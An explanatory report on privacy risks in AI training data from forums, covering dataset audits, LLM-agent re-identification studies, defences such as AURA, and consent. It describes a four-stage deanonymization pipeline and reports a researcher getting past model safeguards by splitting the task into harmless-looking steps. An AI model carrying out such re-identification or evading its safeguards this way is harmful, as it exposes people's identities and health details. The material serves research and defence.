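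Researchers who quote posts in their papers create the same risk on a smaller scale. Hong and colleagues reworded the captions they printed, added false details, and made sure that searches for the altered text didn't lead to the originals. That is feasible for a dozen examples. A developer could have a language model paraphrase a whole corpus, but this would be expensive and would replace much of the human writing that made the forum attractive with the model's prose.

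### What audits find in finished datasets

The most detailed public audit of a scraped training set covers DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its creators warned users that it probably contained sensitive data and released it with a tool that blurs faces by default. They did not remove names, email addresses or identity numbers from the captions. In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection (12.8 million samples) and searched it for personal information.

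The team first ran Presidio, Microsoft's free detection software, which reported 1.3 million names in the captions and 3.3 million in text within the images. Many of its detections were wrong (it labeled random strings of digits as account numbers, for example), so the team counted only what people had checked by eye.

A keyword search found 3,770 possible résumés, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The team then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. This left 168 résumés of people with a public presence, which suggests that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés, allowing for sampling error. Some of the 168 gave home addresses, dates of birth or disabilities, and some named other people, such as the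 applicant's children.

To test the face blurring, the team ran a second face detector on 100,000 random images and checked those in which the original detector had found no face. The original had missed human faces in 854 images, which implies at least 100 million such images in the full collection, though most of the missed faces were small. Even when a face is blurred, the caption may still name the person. The team found 142 samples that linked a full name to a religion, an ethnicity or a sexual orientation, many of them about celebrities.

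The audit shows how much a single protective step can miss at this scale. But CommonPool consists of images and captions, and nobody had filtered its text for identifiers, so the audit doesn't measure how well text filters work on forum posts. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) did test a text filter, though not on forum posts. They used Azure's commercial tool to remove identifiers from patient descriptions in medical exam questions, then imagined an attacker who knows three facts about a patient in slightly different words. The attacker searches the cleaned records for the best match and reads the rest of that record. By this measure, 74% of the original information was still available.

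That figure is a share of information, not of patients identified, and much of the information is symptoms and test results, which the tool was never meant to delete. But the nurse's manager is in much the same position as this attacker, and could use three known facts to find the post and learn the diagnosis from it.

### What stronger protection costs

Deleting symptoms from medical records would protect patients but make the records useless for medicine. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that this problem has no general solution. Whether a sentence is private depends on who is reading it and what they already know, so a filter will either leave private information in or remove nearly everything.

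The available measurements mostly show a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) finds that Presidio and a single rewrite by a language model preserve more of a text's usefulness but allow more re-identification than repeated guess-and-edit rewriting. The repeated rewriting cut re-identification to 11 of 53 cases and kept about 66% of the usefulness. The paper's own method, AURA, protected privacy about as well and kept almost 73%, so better tools can improve the trade-off, though AURA has no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

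Differential privacy adds calibrated randomness so that the result barely depends on any one person's data. Xin and colleagues used it to generate artificial patient descriptions, which leaked the least of anything they tried. But a model answered the exam questions less accurately with those descriptions than with none. In *I Am No One*, a strict version applied to existing texts reduced authorship detection to about 7 out of 100 but made the writing nearly unreadable.

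*Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) treats the choice between these options as a risk assessment that depends on how the data will be used. A researcher counting mentions of fatigue doesn't need details about the nurse's age, unit and brother, but a developer who wants a chatbot to give useful advice about night shifts and multiple sclerosis needs the shifts and the illness, and perhaps the dialysis unit, since lifting patients is tiring.

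## How authors are re-identified from what they wrote

In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how to identify people from their film ratings. Netflix had released its customers' ratings, without names, for a public contest. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared them with ratings posted publicly on the film site IMDb, and found that a handful of films could be enough to match a customer to a public profile. Their method gave obscure films more weight than popular ones, allowed for small differences in scores and dates, and accepted a match only when it was clearly better than the next best.

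The attack needed experts to design and tune it, and data already in a table of films, scores and dates. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, reran it with AI agents to see how much of that expertise is still necessary. They drew 1,000 Netflix users at random, took a few ratings from each, blurred the scores and dates, and asked for the matching record. The agents received plain-language instructions and no ready-made formula. With two ratings per person, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for the original method, depending on its settings. Claude 4.5 did worse than the original method, at 53%, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, every method scored above 97%.

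The same team also tried to identify people from the search histories that AOL released in 2006, which are unstructured. They picked 40 histories in which the same places, jobs or interests kept recurring. An agent with web access identified ten of the 40 people, and the researchers could support each identification with public sources.

Researchers can also identify authors by their style, such as their punctuation and their use of small words like "of" and "but". Older methods need a fair amount of text, and usually a list of suspects with samples of each one's writing. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) cites an earlier Reddit experiment in which software listed the eight most likely authors. The list included the right one 2% of the time when the software had one comment, and 93% when it had 16. If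 a dataset gives each author one consistent code, an attacker can easily collect 16 comments by the same person.

### Inferring facts that nobody stated

Language models can work out personal facts from ordinary posts. If the nurse had left out her town but complained about a closed bridge on her way to work, a model might have identified the town from the bridge. Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that models could infer people's location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy, as Lermen, Swanson and colleagues recount in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). A skilled investigator could pick up the same clues, but a model does it far more cheaply.

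A later system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among four AI agents and gets 85 to 92% of such facts right. The facts don't include names, so AutoProfiler's creators searched LinkedIn by hand to find out who the people were.

### Automating the whole attack

Lermen and colleagues, a team led from ETH Zurich, automated that last step too. Researchers cannot check a guess about a person who is really anonymous, so the team looked for people who had openly linked their accounts. The team then hid the links and tested whether software could find them again.

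Researchers found 338 members of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarized each member's posts and removed names, usernames, personal websites and similar identifiers. It kept employers, colleagues' names, local businesses and hobbies, so the summaries revealed roughly what a pseudonymized forum post would. An AI agent with web search then tried to name each person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%), misidentified 25, and declined to guess for almost all the rest. Its precision, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90%.

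Each profile cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours. The price also matters legally, because whether data counts as anonymous under EU law depends partly on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify people.

The agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics and misidentified five others. Among 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages in a careers forum to get advice on their résumés, it identified nine and misidentified one. With the obvious identifiers removed, many of these people's posts discussed only software engineering in general and didn't mention an employer or a project.

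An agent that uses a commercial search engine is hard to study, since nobody outside can tell how much the engine contributes. The team therefore also built an attack that matches people between two fixed collections of profiles. It has four stages, which the nurse's post can illustrate:

1. Extract. A language model reads everything an account has posted and lists what it gives away. For marshlight, the list would include dialysis nurse, night shifts, age 34 and the town.

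2. Search. Software turns each list into a series of numbers, so that similar lists get similar numbers, and retrieves the closest profiles from the other collection. If that collection consists of professional profiles, the closest might be a few dozen dialysis nurses.

3. Reason. A language model compares the closest profiles in detail and picks one. In some of the tests it could also reject them all.

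4. Calibrate. The attack ranks its matches by how likely they are to be right, and the attacker decides where to stop. A strict cutoff gives few wrong names but also finds fewer people.

The attacker in this example may be able to work out the nurse's name from the job, age and town, and then learn from the post that the nurse has multiple sclerosis. The attacker doesn't need a list of nurses with the disease.

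The team tested the four stages on three datasets. For one, they again used Hacker News and LinkedIn, but this time they started with a known person and looked for the hidden account. The dataset contained 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts to search. A stalker would search in this direction, as would a ward manager who suspects that an employee is posting somewhere.

The other two datasets came from Reddit, where few people link their accounts to their names, so the team split each user's history in two and treated the halves as different people. In one dataset, the halves came from periods at least a year apart, and there were 5,000 users to match among 10,000 candidates. In the other, one half came from r/movies, the main film forum, and the other half from five smaller film forums.

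The team's baseline was Narayanan and Shmatikov's method, adapted to each dataset. For LinkedIn, it compared 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. The table gives recall, the share of people that the attack correctly identified, at two levels of precision.

| Stages used | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit across time, 90% precision | Reddit across time, 99% precision |
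|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style baseline | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and Search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With Reason added | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With all matches ranked against one another | Not used | Not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The comparison with the baseline is a little unfair to the older method. That method ranked the right Hacker News account first for 5.1% of people, but it couldn't reliably separate correct matches from wrong ones, so a strict cutoff removed nearly all of its matches. The stage-by-stage comparison is more informative. It shows that search alone produces good shortlists but chooses poorly from them, and that most of the gain at 99% precision on LinkedIn comes from having a model read the shortlist. A separate passage on pool size reports 33.0% instead of 45.1% for what appears to be the same test. The paper doesn't explain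 the difference, but both figures are hundreds of times the baseline.

This gain may not carry over to every kind of text. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) examines whether AI companies could identify users from their prompts. In preliminary tests, having a language model re-rank the candidate matches cost more and worked no better than simpler methods.

Users of the film forums were much harder to identify. On average, 2.5 films appeared in both halves of a user's history, and nearly half of users had only one such film. At 99% precision, the attack identified 2.8% of users and the baseline identified none. Users who wrote more were much easier to identify. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common between the halves and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

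The attack gradually became harder as the candidate pool grew. On Hacker News, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. If recall keeps falling in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, it would be about 45% with a million candidates. The equivalent estimate for Reddit is 35%, which Lermen and colleagues describe as coarse.

### The Anthropic interviews

The interviews that Anthropic released in December 2025 are a more realistic target, because the participants had not publicly identified themselves and the company had already removed some details. Li tried to trace 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists, choosing those in which a language model had found some mention of published work. The web-searching agent reported high confidence in seven matches, and Li accepted six after comparing the interviews with the publications. In the seventh case,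 the project seemed to be still under review, although the agent had found earlier papers, apparently by the same group.

Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li got around the models' safeguards by breaking the job into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Matching an interview to a publication does not always identify the interviewee. Some of the six publications were theses, which have one author, but a paper with five authors leaves five possible interviewees. Lermen and colleagues later tried to name 33 of the scientists directly. Their agent proposed 11 names, and the team rejected two that contradicted the interviews, leaving nine. They describe this as 50% more matches than Li found, but they also tried more interviews, and the success rates are nearly the same (27% and 25%).

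Both counts are based on detailed similarities in methods, timelines and technical language, because there were no confirmed names to check against. These similarities are persuasive, but a colleague on the same project could share many of them. Only the interviewee or Anthropic could confirm whether a match is correct.

*AgentDoxx*, from Li's own laboratory, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews and tried to reduce this uncertainty. A first pass produced 124 confident answers, but in 60 of them the agent had only found the dataset itself online. The researchers then ran the promising cases up to four times and generally kept those in which the same person came up at least three times, which left 43 matches. Repetition weeds out lucky guesses, but not errors that the model makes consistently.

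Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release and suggested taking the data down, at least temporarily. The company replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that the redactions were "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

### How far the results carry over

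Most of the people in these tests had not been trying to hide their identities. A Hacker News member who links to LinkedIn probably also mentions employers and projects more freely than someone who wants to stay anonymous. Any such details remain in the posts after the link and name are removed. The Reddit careers forum, where the agent found only a quarter of the users, may better indicate how often people can be re-identified when they say little about themselves.

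Split accounts have a different weakness, which is that both halves come from someone who was using one account and had no reason to behave differently in each. A person who opens a second account to ask about an illness may avoid their usual subjects, and perhaps their usual jokes. The test across time also required at least 100 comments on each side of the gap, which excluded anyone who, like the nurse, had posted only once or twice.

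Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall may be too high for these reasons. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be the same in real attacks, since a cautious attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about ordinary users. Even if this is true, precision may be lower in real attacks. Every person in the tests behind the table had a true match in the pool, but most people on LinkedIn have no Hacker News account, so any account an attacker matches to them will be the wrong one.

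Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker compares 10,000 forum accounts with a collection of named profiles. The attack correctly identifies 45% of the accounts whose owner is in the collection. Its false-match rate is 0.5%, meaning it names someone for one in 200 of the accounts whose owner isn't in the collection. Suppose also, for simplicity, that it never names the wrong person when the owner is in the collection.

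| Accounts with a true match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 450 | 45 | 91% |
| 100 (1%) | 45 | 49.5 | 48% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |

The attack is exactly the same in each row. When true matches are rare, the few errors among thousands of unmatched accounts outnumber the correct identifications. The general formula is

precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

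where π is the share of accounts with a true match, R is recall, M is the share of matchable accounts for which the attack picks the wrong person, and F is the false-match rate. The table uses R = 0.45, M = 0 and F = 0.005.

The team tested for this problem with about 5,000 additional Reddit profiles that had no match in the pool. It reports that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the attack could still identify about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision. The test is too small to establish this. By the formula, the false-match rate would have to be about one in a million. A single error among 5,000 profiles would already mean a rate of one in 5,000, so the result must come from a cutoff so strict that the team saw no errors. Seeing no errors in 5,000 profiles is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,700, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the identifications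 would be correct.

Base rates therefore give some protection against an attacker who runs a whole forum through the system and accepts every result. They also create a danger that the attacker will attribute a diagnosis to the wrong person, such as one of the nurse's colleagues. Base rates give much less protection against the ward manager, who has about ten night nurses to consider and good reason to think that one of them wrote the post.

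### Later attacks

*AgentDoxx* includes 822 artificial interviews about real people to get around the lack of confirmed names. The researchers collected facts from web pages linked by people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where members answer questions about their lives and work. A language model then wrote an interview for each person that hinted at those facts without giving the name. The best models identified 47 to 48% of the people. Counting only the answers that a model had marked as highly confident raised precision for the six strongest setups from 18–45% to 89–97%.

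These people, many of them journalists, filmmakers or company founders, are far more visible online than most forum members. Even among them, the risk varied by profession. Counting only confident answers, the models identified an average of 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors. A professor's field, university and publications are easy to look up, and together they often fit only one person.

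With web access turned off, three models that anyone can download still identified 15 to 28% of the people, using knowledge from their training.

Newer models can do this with much less text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify who wrote a single piece of writing without web access, a list of candidates or other writing samples. The Reddit test used 1,258 comments too recent for the models to have seen in training. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, gave the correct username for 31% of them.

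The answer is a username rather than a legal name, so this is only part of a re-identification, but it is the part that a dataset's publisher tries to prevent by replacing marshlight with user_48213. Because every Reddit comment has a username attached, the test also avoids the main weakness of the Hacker News experiments, which relied on people who had revealed who they were.

The risk is concentrated among people who write a lot. Fable 5.2 recognized 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year. The rate was 13% for users with up to 50 posts and 2% for those with none. It also varied by forum, with 79% in one for C++ programmers and 13% in one about anthropology. The model seems to recognize people whose writing was plentiful in its training data. If so, a newcomer like the nurse would be fairly safe from this kind of attack, but the pharmacist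 might not be if they had regularly answered questions for years.

Two further results suggest that the number of recognizable people will grow. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2's predecessor in the test, is less than two months older and recognized only 17% of the comments. When the researchers let Fable 5.2 reason for longer, its accuracy on accounts it had little information about rose from 8% to 38%, though there were only 19 such accounts.

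The model's stated confidence is also a fairly good indicator of whether its answer is right. On the recent texts, which included stories and academic papers as well as Reddit comments, 87% of the answers it rated at 25% confidence or higher were correct.

### Defences

Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how much data anyone can request, watch for scrapers and restrict bulk downloads. These measures could protect future posts but can't do much for the billions of Reddit posts that already circulate as torrents.

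AI companies could train their models to refuse such requests, but at present the models rarely do. In tests by Desai and colleagues, even the Claude models, which refused most often, did so for less than 2% of texts. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals could stop an attack like theirs, since each stage looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking. A company's safeguards also don't restrict someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers, and two of the five best setups in *AgentDoxx* used downloadable models.

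Telling a model to respect privacy reduces re-identification, but part of the improvement is superficial. In *AgentDoxx*, adding an instruction not to identify anyone cut the average success rate from 75% to 22% on a sample of 143 interviews. When a model then withheld a name, the name had already appeared in its search results in 37% of cases, and the model still described the person in 58%. One description included a research field, two named institutions and an unusual job title, which anyone could put into a search engine.

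Changing the text before publication is more dependable, because it works whatever model the attacker uses. The researchers tested this on the same 143 interviews, chosen because at least one model had identified each person, so the results show how much a defence helps people whom a model can already identify. Masking names, the usual practice, lowered the average success rate only to 62%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of the interviews. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34%. Some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details would also make a corpus less suitable for teaching a model facts.

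*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* describes the most promising defence, AURA, which uses the attack itself. A model with web search works out which details could identify a particular person, and another model rewrites only those passages. The team tested AURA on 53 of the Anthropic interviews in which an earlier attack had found a match. Depending on the model, agents could still identify between 26 and 40 of the people after ordinary name removal, but only between none and seven after AURA. When AURA instead used a fixed list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation, agents identified between 3 and 14, so much of the benefit seems to come from looking for each person's own unusual details. For the nurse, that might be the brother with the same disease, which isn't on any standard list.

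When AURA looked for unusual details, it kept 72 to 76% of the information an analyst would want, about as much as with the fixed list. AURA comes from the same laboratory as the attacks, and the comparison covers only 53 interviews. Cost may also limit its use. A publisher can afford to run a search agent on 1,250 interviews, but at around $1 per record, treating several billion posts would cost billions of dollars.

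Most rewriting tools treat each post separately, but ten rewritten posts by the same person may still share habits that no single post reveals. Ma and colleagues address this by generating several versions of each post and choosing among them so that the posts together read less like that person's writing and more like other people's. They tested the method on about 250 users, with up to 16 posts in each set, and report that it makes accounts harder to link as the number of posts grows. It mainly protects against recognition by style, whereas a reader who knows the nurse would look for facts.

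Authors can do less to protect themselves. Desai and colleagues found that having an AI model reword comments to disguise their style reduced Opus 5.5's success at re-identifying Reddit users only from 17% to 10%, because the subject matter still revealed who they were. Leaving less information to combine probably helps most. The nurse could use a new account for each sensitive question, but then the other members would never get to know the nurse.

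## What users agreed to and what they expect

Exposing users to the risk of re-identification would be easier to defend if they had accepted that risk. Most of them accepted a platform's terms of service, and they chose to post where strangers could read what they wrote. Whether either act counts as consent depends on what consent requires.

Data protection law and research ethics broadly agree on four conditions for consent. People must know what will happen to their data, agree to a specific purpose, be able to refuse without losing something they depend on, and be able to change their minds. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), a study of language models as stand-ins for research participants, draws on the philosopher Tom Beauchamp's argument that people must voluntarily authorize what happens, not just be informed about it.

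### What the terms of service cover

Reddit treats anyone who uses its site as having accepted its User Agreement. In the version that took effect in September 2024, users keep ownership of their posts but grant the company a license that is "perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable". The last word lets Reddit pass the permission on to other companies. The agreement names the training of "AI and machine learning models" as one permitted use, and users give up any claim to credit. Saltman, in *Reddit Sells Your Posts to Train AI. How to Make It Stop*, quotes the same wording from the version of 1 July 2026. (The post promotes software for deleting old comments.)

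X has similar terms. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, quotes a version captured on 1 October 2026 in *License Includes AI and Machine Learning Training* (2026). That version allows "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models". A longer excerpt on ConductAtlas also allows X to supply posts to other companies without paying the people who wrote them. ConductAtlas counts AI training clauses on 211 of 343 platforms. That is probably too high, because its examples include an unrelated warning from Credit Karma that chatbots can be inaccurate.

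Bluesky asks users for fewer rights. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) let the company use posts to run, improve and promote the network, and it promises never to sell them without permission. The license also covers "future products and services", which might be broad enough to include some AI features. But Bluesky tells users that it doesn't control what other people do with their posts, and on an open network others can copy nearly everything.

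Suppose the nurse had posted about multiple sclerosis on Reddit in March 2021. She would still have accepted a broad license, since The Stack notes similar wording in earlier versions of the agreement. But Reddit added the example about AI training only in 2024, according to a report it filed in California, and ChatGPT didn't exist when she posted. She could have read the whole agreement without realizing that her post might be used to train AI. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects complaints about AI from social media, includes one from a user who had "only just found out" that an AI company had been training on a platform's posts for two years. A collection of complaints can't show how common this is.

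The agreement is also vague about how posts will be used. The license covers media formats and channels "now known or later developed", and AI training is only one example of what Reddit may do. The nurse can't tell whether her post will help train a search engine, a medical chatbot or an insurer's risk model, and she might feel differently about each.

A Reddit user can only accept the whole agreement or stay away. Saltman found no Reddit setting that excludes a user's public posts from licensing. Reddit is free and nobody has to use it, which is a fair defense of the agreement. *How do terms of service influence social media users dynamics* (2026), a thesis about X, found that engagement fell and more users intended to leave after X made AI training the default. Leaving is a reasonable option for someone who goes to a forum to argue about films, but a much worse one for a nurse who was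 diagnosed six weeks ago and wants to talk to people with the same illness.

Consent fails most clearly when users want to withdraw it, because the license they granted is irrevocable. Even a platform that accepts objections can't apply them to models that have already been trained. When Meta began training on Europeans' posts, Hamburg's data protection authority (2025) warned users that an objection would affect only future training.

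As a contract, the license still gives Reddit and its partners permission to use the text. It doesn't cover outsiders who scrape the site, which the User Agreement forbids without Reddit's written consent. *PETLP* (2025), a proposed procedure for handling social media data in research, quotes Reddit's rule that developers may not train on its content "without explicit consent from Reddit", but no one has to ask the users who wrote it. A developer who uses an unlicensed archive therefore can't cite the User Agreement as evidence that users agreed. A licensed developer can cite it, but the permission it gives fails most of the tests for consent.

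### What people say they want

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who work on AI whether companies should be able to train models on publicly available data "without explicit informed consent". The question gave social media posts as its first example. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favor. The AI practitioners were less opposed, with 64% against and 31% in favor.

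The sample was not representative. Loakman and Lin recruited people in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, and asked them to pass the survey on. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The gap of 90 to 4 is so wide that a better sample would probably still show one, though perhaps smaller. The paper discusses this result in terms of copyright holders' consent, but the question didn't mention copyright, so the answers are just as relevant to a forum member who has never thought of a post as a copyrightable work.

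A Gallup Institute survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany had similar results. It was commissioned by noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group that opposes Meta's training plans, and PPC Land dates the fieldwork to June 2025. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. According to MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025), 66% said they did not want it, which is stronger evidence of opposition because people may tolerate something they don't actively want. Almost three quarters had already heard of the plans, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the opposition.

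These attitudes predate chatbots. *'Simulacrum of Stories'* summarizes an earlier study of Twitter users by Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes, in which many participants thought researchers should not use tweets without explicit consent. Users often didn't know that researchers were using tweets.

Short survey questions can make opinions look simpler than they are. For *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people from Bluesky and Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, between June and August 2026. The interviewees judged an AI feature by its underlying technology, how it was introduced and what people would use it for, and the same person could accept one feature and reject another. Their views were more conditional than news coverage had suggested, which had described these networks as anti-AI, especially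 after Attie, an AI tool for building custom feeds, became the second-most-blocked account on Bluesky. All seven scenarios in the study concerned features such as summarizing a feed or correcting grammar, so it can't show how many users would accept training on their posts, but it suggests that many would want to know who is training what before they answered.

### Whether posting in public amounts to permission

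People who defend scraping often argue that the author chose to publish. Someone who writes on an open page knows that strangers can read, quote and save it. Reddit tells users in its July 2026 privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), that much of the site is "public and accessible to everyone" and that visitors can reshare what users post. Historians and journalists use published material without asking each author, and few people would want them to stop. Asking permission from every author in a corpus the size of Dolma would also be infeasible.

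A researcher may have reasons to go ahead without consent, but those reasons don't show that users consented. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), which tested language models on Bluesky posts, assumed that users knew their posts were public and concluded that the posts raised no privacy concerns. It also acknowledged that users might not expect their posts to be used for research. Both assumptions are plausible, but if users didn't expect research use, the fact that they knew their posts were public is a much weaker defense.

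The usual reply is that people share information within a setting, and the setting has rules about where it may go next. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this contextual integrity. She judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. The nurse shares her diagnosis, and her brother's, with other people who have the disease, in exchange for advice. In a training corpus, the same words go to a developer and anyone else who downloads the file, on terms that have nothing to do with helping her. This can breach the rules of the original setting even though the page was never secret.

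*Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web*, an opinion post, argues that a dataset of one million Bluesky posts, which prompted a protest in 2024, violated the community's norms even if it broke no law. The post describes AI training on web pages as a "bait and switch" because website owners had let search engines crawl their pages to attract readers.

The argument from publication is strong for a technical answer. Suppose a programmer explains on an open forum why a database query runs slowly. The explanation contains almost nothing personal and is meant for anyone with the same problem, including strangers who find it through a search engine ten years later. A model that learns and repeats the fix does much of what the programmer hoped the post would do. The programmer may still object that a company is making money from the answer without giving credit. Mahinpei and colleagues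 cite interviews in which creative workers judged AI tools partly by consent, credit and compensation. These complaints are reasonable but concern fairness more than exposure.

The argument is weak for the nurse's post. She made it public because she needed to reach people she didn't know, and a closed group might not have included the pharmacist who answered. She accepted that a stranger might read her question, but not necessarily that a searchable archive would keep a permanent copy, which her manager could find after she had deleted the original.

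One difficulty with Nissenbaum's approach is that somebody has to decide what the rules of a setting are. Members of a multiple sclerosis forum might welcome research on fatigue, disagree about a medical chatbot and object to an advertising model. Some would want researchers to ask first even for the fatigue study, while others would be annoyed if the researchers didn't do the study at all. The approach is more useful for explaining why a particular use feels like a betrayal than for justifying a developer's collection of a whole website.

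### How research ethics boards treat public posts

University review boards have had to decide for years how to treat research that uses public posts. US federal rules define a human subject as a living person with whom a researcher interacts, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Copying public posts involves no interaction, and a board may decide that an open web page isn't private. Boards have therefore often treated such projects as exempt or outside the rules. But whether information is private depends partly on whether people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, which is hard to judge for a support group that anyone can read but few outsiders do.

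Mahinpei and colleagues obtained informed consent from 20 adults, and paid each of them $30, for an interview about AI features. But *What Parents Can See* (2026) analyzes Reddit posts about young people's use of AI companions without consent from the people who wrote them, many of whom are minors. The researchers argue that consent was "not practicable" at that scale and that contacting teenagers about sensitive posts would itself have been a problem. The second reason is a good one, because an unexpected message from a researcher could frighten a teenager who thought nobody had noticed the post.

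Guidance for internet researchers generally calls for protecting the people studied when getting their consent is impracticable. In its 2020 guidelines, the Association of Internet Researchers rejects a simple division between public and private and asks researchers to judge each case, taking more care with more vulnerable people. It suggests that a researcher with a very large dataset could at least seek consent from the few people whom a paper will quote. *What Parents Can See* follows 2024 guidance by Fiesler and colleagues. The paper prints no usernames or post IDs, and it paraphrases every quotation so that a search won't lead to the person who wrote the post.

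Those protections apply more to the paper than to the data. The team plans to release the IDs of all the posts so that others can rebuild the collection. It will withhold the text and its own labels, because a labeled collection would make it easier to profile individual teenagers. But, as with the OP-R1 corpus, anyone with a public archive of Reddit could match the IDs to usernames and find young people who have written about AI companions.

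Companies that train commercial models and volunteers who compile archives usually don't need an ethics board's approval. A board that approves one study also doesn't control what other people later do with the dataset.

### People whom individual consent leaves out

The nurse's brother never visited the forum. Platforms deal with people like him by making the author responsible. Under Bluesky's terms, anyone who posts warrants that they have secured all the necessary "rights, licenses, consents, and releases", so the nurse is treated as having already asked him. Even if she had asked, he would have agreed only to a question on a forum, because she couldn't have told him about uses she didn't know of. He also has no account through which to object. Hamburg's data protection authority (2024) raised a similar problem with Meta, which also trains on data it buys from other companies, so people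 who have never used its services may be affected.

Minors can't always give valid consent, and a scraper often can't tell which users are minors. Reddit requires users to be at least 13. Anyone between 13 and adulthood states, by using the site, that a legal guardian has reviewed and accepted the terms, though presumably few guardians have.

The law requires more than this in some situations. Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026) summarize the main rules in *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*. The GDPR requires a parent's authorization for children under 16, though a country may lower that limit to as young as 13. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires verifiable parental consent before a service collects personal information, including screen names, from a child under 13. But the American law covers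 services that are aimed at children or knowingly collect their data, and someone who scrapes a general forum may not know any member's age. Meta says that it trains only on posts by adults, but these can still include information about children, such as a mother's public post about her son's illness.

Authors who have died or left the platform can't respond to new terms. Someone who stopped using Reddit in 2022 never saw the sentence about AI training, but the license they granted doesn't expire. When an author has died, relatives may want the posts deleted or kept as a record of the person. They may also not know the account exists, since a pseudonym can hide the author even from family. The American research rules protect only living people.

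Communities may object even when individual members don't. The moderators of a support group might reasonably fear that members will stop describing their symptoms if they expect companies to copy their posts. Reddit's moderators can set rules for their own forums, but Reddit can overrule them, and they need its written approval to make agreements with outsiders on a forum's behalf. The company says it consulted a group of moderators about its licensing policy (Pixel Envy, *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts*), but they had no veto. Techzine, reporting on Reddit's deal with OpenAI, concluded that users' revolt had had virtually no effect.

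Mastodon gives its members more say, although the organization behind it still makes the final decision. After users complained that its first terms of service sounded too corporate, the organization started again and put a new draft to community review (Kollmann, 2026, *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers*). It adopted the comments it considered legally correct and useful. The new terms, which took effect on 31 August 2026, apply only to the two servers the organization runs, and every other server sets its own.

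*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes "consent assemblies" that would decide on behalf of everyone affected. Users and non-users would learn about a proposed use of data, hear evidence, deliberate and vote. In the paper's example, an assembly refuses to let platforms train AI on photos and videos that people have already uploaded, mainly because people couldn't have foreseen generative AI when they first agreed. A later assembly could reconsider for newer uploads, or allow only some types of images. The example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of public opinion.

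An assembly would give a voice to the brother, or at least to people in his position. But it would replace each person's decision with a collective one. If the assembly voted yes, the nurse's post would go into the corpus because other people had agreed to it.

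## How people and websites can refuse, and whether refusals are obeyed

Companies and researchers rarely ask before they copy posts, so people who object usually have to opt out. An opt-out is a signal or request not to collect or use data that would otherwise be used by default. Websites, not the people who write posts, control most of the opt-outs in the table, and most of these work only if the collector chooses to respect them.

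| Mechanism | Who sets it | What it covers | Who has to act on it | If they ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The site's operator | Fetching pages | Each crawler | The site can try to block the crawler. Legal remedies depend on the country |
| Shared training signal in robots.txt | The site's operator | Training generative models | Developers that have promised to read it | They break a public promise |
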